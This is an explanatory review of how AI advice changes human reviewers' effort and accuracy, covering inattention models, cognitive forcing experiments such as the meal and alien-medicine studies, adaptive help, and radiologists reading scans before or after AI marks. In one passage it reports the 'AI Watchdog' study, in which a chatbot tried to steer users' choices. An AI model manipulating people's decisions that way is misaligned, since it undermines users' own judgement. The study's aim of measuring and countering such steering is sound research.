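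Now an AI flags every severe patient and nobody else. The doctor treats the flagged patients at once, for a payoff of 3 each. Of the unflagged patients, a third are low-risk and two thirds are contraindicated. Finding every low-risk patient would add 1/3 to the average payoff per unflagged patient, but the inquiry needed to be certain would reduce it by 0.64. Partial inquiries aren't worthwhile either. No inquiry is worthwhile when the average of e^(payoff from treatment/λ) over the unflagged patients is 1 or less, and here it is e/3 + 2e^(−3)/3 = 0.94. So the doctor makes no inquiries and treats none of the unflagged patients.

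| Patient group | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Share that the doctor treats without the AI | Share that the doctor treats with the AI | Change in gross utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% | −0.133 |
| Contraindicated | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% | +0.026 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% | +0.043 |

Gross utility is now 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, 17.6% lower than without the AI. Net utility is also 0.300, two and a half times its value without the AI. The patients as a whole do worse even though the advice contains no errors and the doctor responds to it sensibly.

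Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown". Before the AI was introduced, a single inquiry identified the severe patients, which made it worth the effort, and also identified many low-risk patients. The AI now identifies the severe patients without an inquiry, and identifying the low-risk patients isn't worth an inquiry on its own.

As in the models of the previous section, the harm depends on how well the doctor would do alone. Recalculating the example for other prices of knowledge gives:

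| Price of knowledge (λ) | Gross utility without the AI | Gross utility with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.300 |

When inquiries take little effort, the doctor still makes some after seeing no flag, and the loss shrinks to about 5%. When they take a lot of effort, the unaided doctor finds out so little that the flag greatly improves the decision. The loss is greatest in between, where the doctor inquires a lot without the AI but has only a weak reason to keep inquiring with it.

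### Advice that redirects attention

Advice can also do harm without stopping the inquiry altogether. Chen and colleagues describe a triage task with three urgent categories and one routine category. Correctly sorting an urgent case is worth 30, and correctly sorting a routine one is worth 5. Routine cases make up 62% of the total, and the rest are split evenly among the urgent categories. Learning about a case takes a great deal of effort in this example (λ = 100).

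Without an AI, the reviewer never labels a case as routine, because guessing one of the urgent categories has an expected payoff of 3.8 (30 × 12.7%), against 3.1 (5 × 62%) for guessing "routine". They therefore spend all their effort on telling the urgent categories apart. The AI then shows either a 70% chance that the case is routine, which happens four times out of five, or a 30% chance. When it shows 70%, "routine" becomes the better guess, and the reviewer chooses it 85% of the time and puts much less work into separating the urgent cases that remain.

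Chen and colleagues call this "attention dilution". Gross utility falls by only 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567, but the reviewer's accuracy on each type of case changes much more. Based on the figures in the example, the reviewer correctly sorts 19% of urgent cases, down from 40%, and 77% of routine cases, up from zero. Team accuracy, which counts every case equally, rises from 15% to 55%. An organisation that tracked only team accuracy would see a large improvement and miss that its reviewers now get about half as many urgent cases right.

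This kind of harm requires unequal stakes. When the task is to name the correct category and the effort of an inquiry is measured by entropy, advice never lowers gross utility if every category matters equally, however many categories there are. If some categories matter more than others, advice can lower gross utility, but only when there are at least four categories. The treatment example needed only three states because the doctor was deciding on treatment, not naming the patient's group.

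### Better advice can hurt before it helps

Improving an AI's advice can do harm, even though an AI that revealed the truth about every patient would help the doctor. Suppose the AI at first gives no advice, then flags severe patients in a growing share of cases, and the doctor always knows whether it is switched on. Gross utility falls from 0.364 to 0.300. If the AI then begins to give a full diagnosis in some cases, gross utility rises towards 0.6, but it doesn't return to 0.364 until the AI gives a full diagnosis in about 21% of cases.

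Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some form of advice lowers gross utility. The path resembles the U-shaped curve in Dell'Acqua's model, but they don't show that AI systems tend to follow this path as they improve. A developer might improve an AI in a way that avoids the dip.

Another of their examples shows a larger absolute loss. A reviewer can choose a safe option, which always pays 3, or one of two bold options, each of which pays 6 if it is right and loses 12 if the other is right. Without advice, the reviewer investigates, always chooses a bold option and averages 5.36. The AI's advice leaves the reviewer nearly certain half the time and undecided between the two bold options the other half. When undecided, the reviewer mostly chooses the safe option, and the average falls to 4.42. With complete information, the average would be 5.72.

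Making advice easier to understand can also worsen decisions. If working out what the AI means takes more effort than investigating the case directly, a sensible reviewer ignores the AI and investigates. A clearer explanation reduces that effort, so the reviewer may read the advice and stop investigating. Chen and colleagues prove that this can reduce gross utility.

### Why other two-state models find harm

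The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model also faces only two possibilities, yet a more precise AI can do harm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two models make different assumptions about the effort an inquiry takes.

Boyacı and colleagues show the difference with a reviewer who can only buy ready-made tests. Each test costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 70% of the time. A reviewer who starts at 50% does best to take one test, which yields 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Now suppose a free and error-free machine rules out "good" in 18% of cases and raises its probability to 61% in the others. Another test would still yield only 0.6, so the reviewer settles for 61%. They are right in 68% of cases overall, down from 70%. (In the original example, the belief rises to 60% and accuracy falls to 66.7%, but at exactly 60% the reviewer would be indifferent about testing.)

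Boyacı and colleagues consider it "not credible" that free, accurate information would make someone less accurate, and they count this prediction against the model with fixed tests. That is a weak argument if the question is whether such harm can happen. The reviewer in the example behaves sensibly but can't do better because of how the tests are priced.

Under rational inattention, a reviewer can always learn a little more. With the earlier 90% stopping point, a reviewer who is 85% sure after seeing the AI's advice can raise their confidence to 90% at a cost of 0.044, for a gain of 0.05. The fixed-price reviewer has to run a whole test or none, so their accuracy drops suddenly at the point where they stop testing.

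But being able to do a small amount of work isn't enough to prevent advice from doing harm. The burden of a given amount of work must also fall as the reviewer becomes more certain. Suppose that there are only two possible states and a reviewer can choose any effort e between 0 and 1. That effort reveals the truth with probability e and imposes a burden of 0.3125 × e², whatever they already believe. Starting from 50%, they choose e = 0.8 and are right 90% of the time. If an AI has made them 75% sure, they choose e = 0.4 and are right only 85% of the time.

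### Which assumption is closer to real reviewing?

Reading further in an open file resembles rational inattention, because the reviewer can stop at any point and someone who is nearly sure may need only a glance at one more page. Many other inquiries come in fixed units. A biopsy or a call to a former employer takes the same time and money whether the reviewer is 50% or 85% sure beforehand. Because so much valuable evidence comes from inquiries like these, the fixed-price models are probably the better guide when a reviewer has to get new information, and the two-state theorem offers little reassurance in those cases.

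Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, found that a worker's behaviour can change abruptly even when the effort of checking varies smoothly, because the worker first chooses whether to do the task by hand or give it to the AI. In their main example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and values success over failure at 14. Suppose this worker is bad at spotting the AI's errors, and the effort of doing the task by hand counts as 1 on the same scale. Delegating to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time would lose them 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, which is more than the effort saved, so they do the work themselves. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss is only 0.7, so they delegate without checking and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

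There is little evidence on how people actually adjust their effort. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician from a dataset of diagnoses made with and without AI. The clinician's average time per case fell from 172.5 to 116.8 when the AI's output was available. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with the AI. The fact-checkers described earlier also spent less time on statements where the AI was confident, but they didn't stop checking. Averages like these are equally consistent with a reviewer who does a little less on every case and one who skips some cases entirely. Distinguishing between the two would require data on how effort varies from case to case.

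*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model, not a person, as the reviewer of another model's drafts. The reviewer could look up as many as nine lines. It checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, but it used partial checks less than was optimal. If people behave the same way, their effort is closer to all-or-nothing than assumed by the models in which effort varies smoothly, though a single AI reviewer is weak evidence for that.

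The two-state theorem also assumes that reviewers combine evidence correctly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) drops that assumption. If the reviewer and the AI have drawn on the same evidence, a reviewer who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts that evidence twice. A more capable AI can then make the team less accurate, even when there are two states and effort plays no part. A reviewer who allowed for the overlap would do at least as well with the AI's advice as either the reviewer or the AI would alone.

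### When to hold the advice back

In the treatment example, delaying the AI's flag could raise gross utility. If the doctor makes the same inquiries as they would without an AI and only then sees which patients are severe, gross utility is 0.407, compared with 0.364 with no AI and 0.300 when the doctor sees the flag first. Utility is higher because the doctor treats every severe patient and still finds nearly half of the low-risk ones.

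However, this works only if the doctor isn't counting on the flag. Otherwise, like the hiring manager in the previous section, they make no effort in advance, and gross utility is 0.300, the same as if the flag had come first.

When the delay works, it raises gross utility by 0.107 per patient compared with showing the flag first, but the doctor's inquiries require effort equivalent to 0.244. If the organisation counts that effort as a loss, the delay is worthwhile only when the organisation values a patient's benefit more than about 2.3 times as highly as the doctor does.

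Delaying advice can also do harm, as it could for Dell'Acqua's recruiter. In the example where only 5% of cases are good, a result that arrived too late for further inquiry would leave accuracy at 95% instead of 98.3%, because a 30% probability that the case is good isn't enough to change the reviewer's verdict.

Withholding advice until after the inquiry can help only where the advice would otherwise stop a valuable inquiry or turn it towards something less important. A designer can check for this before changing anything by recording follow-up tests, searches and record reviews alongside the final decisions, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Delaying the advice may help if reviewers who see it first order fewer of the tests that used to change their minds. If they order the same tests, or better-chosen ones, they should have the advice from the start.

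## Answering first, waiting, or asking for the AI's advice

Holding advice back can help only if reviewers use the delay to look at the case. Interface rules that push them to do so are called "cognitive forcing". The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who are about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice by testing three designs, in which people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Later experiments have given little reason to revise that result.

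### What each delay should do

Reviewers who have to answer first have already reached a verdict when they see the AI's answer. This makes them less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, meaning to start from it and adjust too little. Buçinca and colleagues also expected people to become curious when the AI disagreed with them and to read its explanation more closely.

But reviewers who expect good advice can just type in a guess as their first answer. Even a careful first answer can cause trouble, because people tend to look for confirmation of it. In the quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, expert players agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI teammates. Players who had started out wrong missed only 3.9% of their chances to switch to a correct suggestion, but they missed 64.5% when one of the AIs suggested the same wrong answer.

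Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second pause, during which the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. They hoped that people would form their own hypothesis in the meantime and then check the AI's explanation against it. A pause also reduces the time saved by accepting the advice. If judging a case takes 45 seconds and accepting the AI's answer takes 5, accepting normally saves 40 seconds. With a 30-second pause, it saves 10. This works only if the reviewer can't do anything else during the pause. Someone with several cases open can work on another one until the advice is ready.

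With advice on request, the reviewer sees the case and a button that reveals the AI's advice. Having to click should make people consider whether they need help, which requires some thought about the case. It also avoids the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke when it contradicts what someone already thinks. But some people may click every time, which adds a step without making them more selective about using the advice, and overconfident people may never click and so get no help from the AI.

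### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed a photo of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that was similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so guessing would find the right ingredient to replace 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

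The researchers simulated an AI that found the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. On the others it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates, which in these meals was a low-carb food. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photo. There were six conditions:

- No AI: only the photo and the two lists.
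- Explanation: the AI's list of ingredients and its four best replacements, with the estimated effect of each on carbohydrates and flavour.
- Uncertainty: the same, plus the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure.
- Answer first: the participant made both choices, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could revise them.
- Wait: the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.
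- On request: they appeared if the participant clicked a button.

The second and third conditions are close to full disclosure, and Buçinca and colleagues group them as "simple" explanations. The last three are the forcing designs. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

| Result | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
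|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The figures for when the AI was right are approximate because they are derived from the rows above and below them. The other figures come from the experiment.

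On the questions where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to its bad advice, a statistically significant improvement. Across all questions, however, accuracy was practically the same with the forcing designs as with the simple explanations.

Cognitive forcing reduced mistakes where the AI was wrong but added nearly as many where it was right. On 100 questions like these, people with simple explanations would make about 44 mistakes in finding the carbohydrate source, including 23 where the AI was wrong and 21 where it was right. People with cognitive forcing would make about 43, including 18 where the AI was wrong and 25 where it was right. The AI alone would make 25, fewer than any of the groups. People in the forcing groups made more mistakes by failing to use good advice than by following bad advice.

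The experiment also doesn't show which delay designers should choose, since the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The participants may have been less careful than most professional reviewers. The researchers excluded 49 people who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen an ingredient that wasn't on the plate.

Buçinca and colleagues split the participants by "need for cognition", a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but the rise from 3% to 6% among those low in it was not significant. On the easier task of finding the carbohydrate source, the two groups gained about equally, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Neither group became significantly more accurate overall.

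With simple explanations, people who enjoy thinking chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are naturally wary of AI. The other group was no more likely to be right, because they made more mistakes of their own.

### Answering first against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) followed up on one of the three designs and measured how much time it adds. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The best medicine earned a full point, and one that worked but matched fewer of the symptoms earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% by itself. Some participants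 saw its recommendation and explanation from the start, while others had to answer first.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers on the screen. Without the timers:

- People with no AI scored 58% and took 63 seconds per puzzle.
- People who saw the advice first scored 74% and took 48 seconds.
- People who answered first scored 75% and took 65 seconds.

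The one-point difference in score between the last two groups was not significant, but the difference in speed was. At those speeds, people would earn about 56 points an hour with the advice shown first and about 42 when answering first. People who answered first agreed less often with advice that was wrong or second-best (37% of the time, against 51%), though Swaroop and colleagues don't report that gap as significant either. Both groups outscored the AI working alone, so people and the AI already worked well together when the advice was shown first.

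Participants who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers were removed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people had timers either throughout or not at all. Without timers, whether people answered before or after seeing the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, time or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster but relied more on bad advice, and accuracy was again similar. Answering first therefore protected people from bad advice mainly when they were short of time, even though it also took them longer.

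People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the half of participants who overrelied less did better than either the AI or unaided people, while the other half did not. Swaroop and colleagues suggest making only the people who overrely answer first. This seems more promising than slowing everyone down, but they did not test it on new participants.

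The quiz tournament had more favourable results after a first answer, at least with experts. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AIs' suggestions and 81.7% afterwards. They would have scored 77.6% by always picking a correct AI suggestion when there was one. They kept 98% of the answers they had got right on their own. The teams seem to have taken their first answers seriously even though these earned no points, perhaps because people who enter quiz tournaments like answering questions. But since no team saw the suggestions first, the tournament can't show whether the order helped.

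### Questions about a finished draft

Reviewers can't easily give their own answer first when the AI has written a long report. An alternative is to show them the work and make them answer questions about it before they can accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews and tidying council meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

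Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a third had to consider what would happen if the most critical step failed or changed, and a fourth did both. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers scored on whether the participant had caught the flaw or correctly found none.

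People who looked for assumptions overrelied on the AI significantly less than people who answered the what-if question. The group that just clicked "Proceed" fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore suggests that asking people to look for assumptions is better than asking the what-if question, but it does not show that either is better than asking no question.

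A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the "Proceed" group, which would mean that the question did harm. But people also did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. The analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate answers, in which case the question helped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way.

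In a different setting, *AI Watchdog* (2026) also found no significant benefit from making people reply to a warning. In the study, 150 people did tasks with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A simple warning at the right moment cut how often they went along with the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning.

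Designers can also leave out part of the AI's explanation so that the reviewer has to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested these partial explanations in 2025. Ghosh and colleagues cite partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance, but according to *AI Watchdog* they reduced it less than full explanations did. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that the effect on how people engaged with the AI again depended on their need for cognition.

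*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) offers one reason why forcing designs might disappoint. The AI still explains only the option it recommends, however long its advice is delayed. A doctor who uses the delay to think of a different diagnosis gets no help in testing it. On this view, reviewers also need information about the alternatives. The fact-checking study from Google DeepMind is broadly consistent with this, since reviewers there at first did best with evidence and no verdict.

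### When asking is worthwhile

Advice on request gives the reviewer an extra decision to make. The acceptance rule from the first section extends to it. If asking costs k, and a reviewer who has studied the case would go with whichever answer is more likely to be right, asking pays when:

**(P(AI) − P(human)) × (g + b) > k**

As before, g is the reward for a correct decision and b is the penalty for a wrong one. The variable k could represent a delay, a fee, or the embarrassment of needing help.

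Suppose g and b are both 10 and studying a case takes effort worth 2. After studying, the reviewer is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The AI is right on 85% of both. Asking about a hard case is then worth 0.25 × 20 = 5, and asking about an easy one is worth nothing. But the reviewer could also ask straight away without studying the case. The expected payoffs are:

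- Ask at once and accept the answer: 8.5 − 1.5 − k = 7 − k
- Study every case and ask about the hard ones: 9 − 1 − 2 − k/2 = 6 − k/2
- Study every case and never ask: 7.75 − 2.25 − 2 = 3.5

The reviewer does best by asking at once every time if k is below 2, and by never asking if k is above 5. Between those values, they study each case and ask when they need to. The table compares this reviewer with an overconfident one, who has the same ability but believes they are right on 80% of the hard cases.

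| Cost of asking (k) | Accuracy of a reviewer who knows their own ability | Accuracy of an overconfident reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as full disclosure) | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 90% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Making the advice moderately hard to get raises the first reviewer's accuracy by 5 points and lowers the second's by 7.5. The second reviewer is overconfident and thinks that asking about a hard case is worth only 1, so when the effort of asking is set at 3, they rely on themselves. In an organisation with equal numbers of both, average accuracy would fall by 1.25 points. Whether advice on request improves accuracy therefore depends on how well people know when they need help.

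The evidence on that is mixed. The fact-checkers in the first section were overconfident about their own findings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person based on that person's health, goals and preferences. When advice was available on request, people low in need for cognition rarely asked for it. People high in need for cognition were more than twice as eager to see it.

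Asking for the AI's advice seems to depend partly on how much someone enjoys information. People high in this trait also tend to make better decisions to begin with. In the meal experiment, they found the carbohydrate source 67% of the time, against 44% for the others. Worryingly, the people who would gain most from the AI's help may therefore be the least likely to request it.

Experts who can watch the AI's performance do better, though they are slow to react. In another phase of the quiz tournament, the AI teammates could answer for the team, and a wrong answer shut the team out of that question and could cost points. Players could mute an AI for the rest of the game, without knowing what it would say. They were deciding whether to let the AI act, not whether to ask for its advice, but they still had to judge in advance whether it would help.

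The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. They achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of their decisions came too late, often after they had lost points because of the AI. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and missed correct answers from the AI.

The quiz players decided when to consult the AI mostly by how accurate it had been recently, which they knew because the game showed them whether its answers were right. Many reviewers don't get such feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Reviewers without this feedback are unlikely to judge as well as the quiz players when the AI is worth consulting.

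### Matching the help to the person and the case

If people don't reliably ask for help when they should, software could choose the kind of help for them. In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues first gave 142 people a random mixture of four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only on request. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from past results which actions tend to work well, to choose the best option for each situation. The choice took into account the person's need for cognition, how well they had done so far, what the question was about, and whether the AI was right.

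The researchers tested the result in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants who got help that the software had chosen to improve accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. They also did better than people who always saw only an explanation, people who got a random kind of help, people working alone, and the AI alone. This is the clearest gain in accuracy of any approach in this section.

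However, the researchers simplified the experiment by giving the software information that a real system would lack, namely whether the AI's recommendation was correct. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. With only two options, a system with this information could switch to the other option whenever its recommendation was wrong, and so always be right. The experiments do show that people benefit when the form of help suits the situation, but not how much of the gain would remain with an AI that has to estimate its own uncertainty. The same question arises for systems that choose when to advise and when to stay silent.

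The same study also tried to select help that would teach people to do the task better without AI. This was much less successful. The software chosen for learning beat the software chosen for accuracy only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. Long-term skill is one of the better arguments for making people think before they see an answer, but these results support it only weakly.

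### Do people put up with the friction?

The ratings in the meal experiment give only moderate support to the objection that people dislike all these designs and will find ways around them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task about equally difficult with both.

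People high in need for cognition, who gained most from the forcing designs, also disliked them most. They rated these designs significantly lower on both trust and willingness to use them, while people low in the trait rated both kinds of design about the same. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. That might be a real conflict between comfort and accuracy, but people who trust the AI are also more likely to follow its mistakes whatever the interface looks like.

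In other cases people have welcomed the extra work. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried the assumptions question, the what-if question and the plain "Proceed" button. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and only one preferred the button. One participant complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". In the larger experiment, people rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either alone, but the assumptions question alone led to the most accurate feedback. Even favourable ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a measure works.

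The participants in these studies were all paid and used the tools for an hour or less. A reviewer with a daily quota has more reason to resent a delay. In the alien puzzles, answering first took 17 seconds longer per case, or about a third more time. To meet a quota, the reviewer would have to work longer or rush, and rushing would defeat the purpose of answering first.

There is little direct evidence on how professionals react to such measures over months of use. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give to language models when making decisions, warns that cognitive forcing may make people more likely to defer to automation. It mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. People could similarly stop thinking about a required first answer once typing something into the box becomes a habit. *AI Watchdog* also cites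 a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice.

Buçinca and colleagues propose limiting the friction to the small share of cases where it seems likely to change the decision. If answering first adds 17 seconds and applies to one case in ten, the average delay falls to 1.7 seconds, and people can still accept good advice quickly on the other nine. Picking the right cases is hard, because a designer who could identify the AI's errors in advance would have little need for a reviewer. Selecting cases by the AI's stated confidence would miss the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. Medical imaging offers evidence on professionals, as researchers there have compared reading a scan before and after seeing the software's marks.

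## Reading scans before or after seeing the AI's marks

For decades, radiologists have had software that marks suspicious spots on scans, so medical imaging has the longest practical record of varying the timing of advice. In second reading, a professional version of answering first, the doctor reads the scan unaided, then sees the AI's marks and looks again. In concurrent reading, the marks are on the screen from the start.

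When doctors search a scan for abnormalities, they seem to get similar results whether they see the AI's marks before or after their own reading, but seeing them afterwards takes longer. When doctors judge something they have already seen, much of the AI's advice can go to waste if it comes after their own verdict, because they rarely change a verdict they have just given.

### Why the software started out as a second reader

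The main argument for second reading is safety. If the doctor finishes searching before the marks appear, they can't cut that search short because the software failed to mark a tumour. The marks may cause false alarms, but they can also point to something the doctor overlooked. However, a doctor who is counting on the marks may do the first search less carefully, like the hiring manager in the models above.

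Second reading is also cheaper to test. *An Architecture for Computer-Aided Detection and Radiologic Measurement of Lung Nodules* describes a typical early trial, in which a radiologist read 15 CT scans unaided and then with the software's output. This design gives results with and without the software in one sitting. Testing concurrent reading requires the same doctor to return weeks later, after forgetting the cases. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier researchers had found similar results with both designs and preferred the single-sitting one, which took less time and money. Manufacturers who had tested their software as a second reader could then get it cleared for that use.

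The drawback is that the doctor has to read each scan twice. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this is why the software was slow to catch on. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that experienced radiologists regard the second reading as a "time-thief". By then, manufacturers had validated most commercial products for either second or concurrent reading.

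### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, they decided whether each of 33 findings was present, how likely it was, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more.

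Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight entered provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers. Between 10 and 13 experts had already labelled each X-ray, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it. The researchers deliberately picked many X-rays on which the experts disagreed.

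| Result | AI's output from the start | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Wanted a second opinion on something they reported but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
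| Found the AI useful (share of X-rays) | 36% | 17% |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the lead radiologist expected little disagreement among experts.

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Like the volunteers in the meal experiment, they avoided some of its mistakes but also passed up some of its good advice. In the table, answering first gains 4 points where the AI is wrong and loses 2 where it is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of findings. The 4-point gain is also well within the margin of error.

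Overall accuracy is less informative here than the types of error, because only 7% of the findings were present. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%, higher than both groups and close to the AI's 94%. When radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, 42% of the findings they reported were present. The figure was 39% when they answered first and 52% for the AI alone. Both groups and the AI missed between 16% and 18% of the findings that were present.

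The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers and kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the flags. The experiment therefore compared, in effect, reading scans with an AI to reading them almost without one.

This also makes it possible to estimate how much the red triangles influenced the radiologists. Those who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored just below the 60% threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. Most of this 15-point difference must come from the X-rays themselves, so the triangles seem to account for roughly half of the 28-point difference in the other group.

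Seeing the triangles early made little difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, 67% of radiologists with the early output reported it, against 65% of those who answered first. For non-critical findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings. If so, answering first protects people from being swayed mainly on less important findings. However, the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

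Seeing the AI's output early also helped radiologists decide when to ask for help. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the output early wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% of the time for those who answered first. These rates are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

Surprisingly, answering first took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray, perhaps because the radiologists who answered first spent so little time on the AI's output. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so an experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference.

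### Finding nodules on lung scans

Radiologists who screen people for lung cancer search CT scans for nodules, small round spots that are occasionally early tumours. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of nodules that the doctor finds, and specificity, the share of people without nodules whom the doctor clears.

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of AI for lung screening, covering 19,770 people. Only one study, by Hsu and colleagues in Taiwan, tested both concurrent reading, where readers see the AI's marks from the start, and second reading, where they see the marks after first reading the scan alone. Its six readers had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 81% with concurrent reading, and 80% and 82% with second reading.

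Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies of lung scans, not all of them from screening. The AI raised sensitivity by 12 to 18 percentage points in the five studies of second reading and by 8 to 16 points in the three of concurrent reading. (Hsu and colleagues count towards both, with a rise from 64% to 82% for second reading and to 80% for concurrent reading.)

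The studies differ in too many other ways for this to show that second reading has a small advantage. Unaided sensitivity was 21% to 74% in the second-reading studies but never below 64% in the concurrent ones, so readers in the concurrent studies had less room to improve. Singh and colleagues also classify one study as concurrent when comparing sensitivities but elsewhere describe its software as a second reader.

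Second reading doesn't prevent false alarms. The largest increase in the review, from 1.1 to 3.0 per scan, came from two inexperienced radiologists who had read every scan unaided first. Singh and colleagues couldn't compare false alarms between the two orders because too few studies reported them properly.

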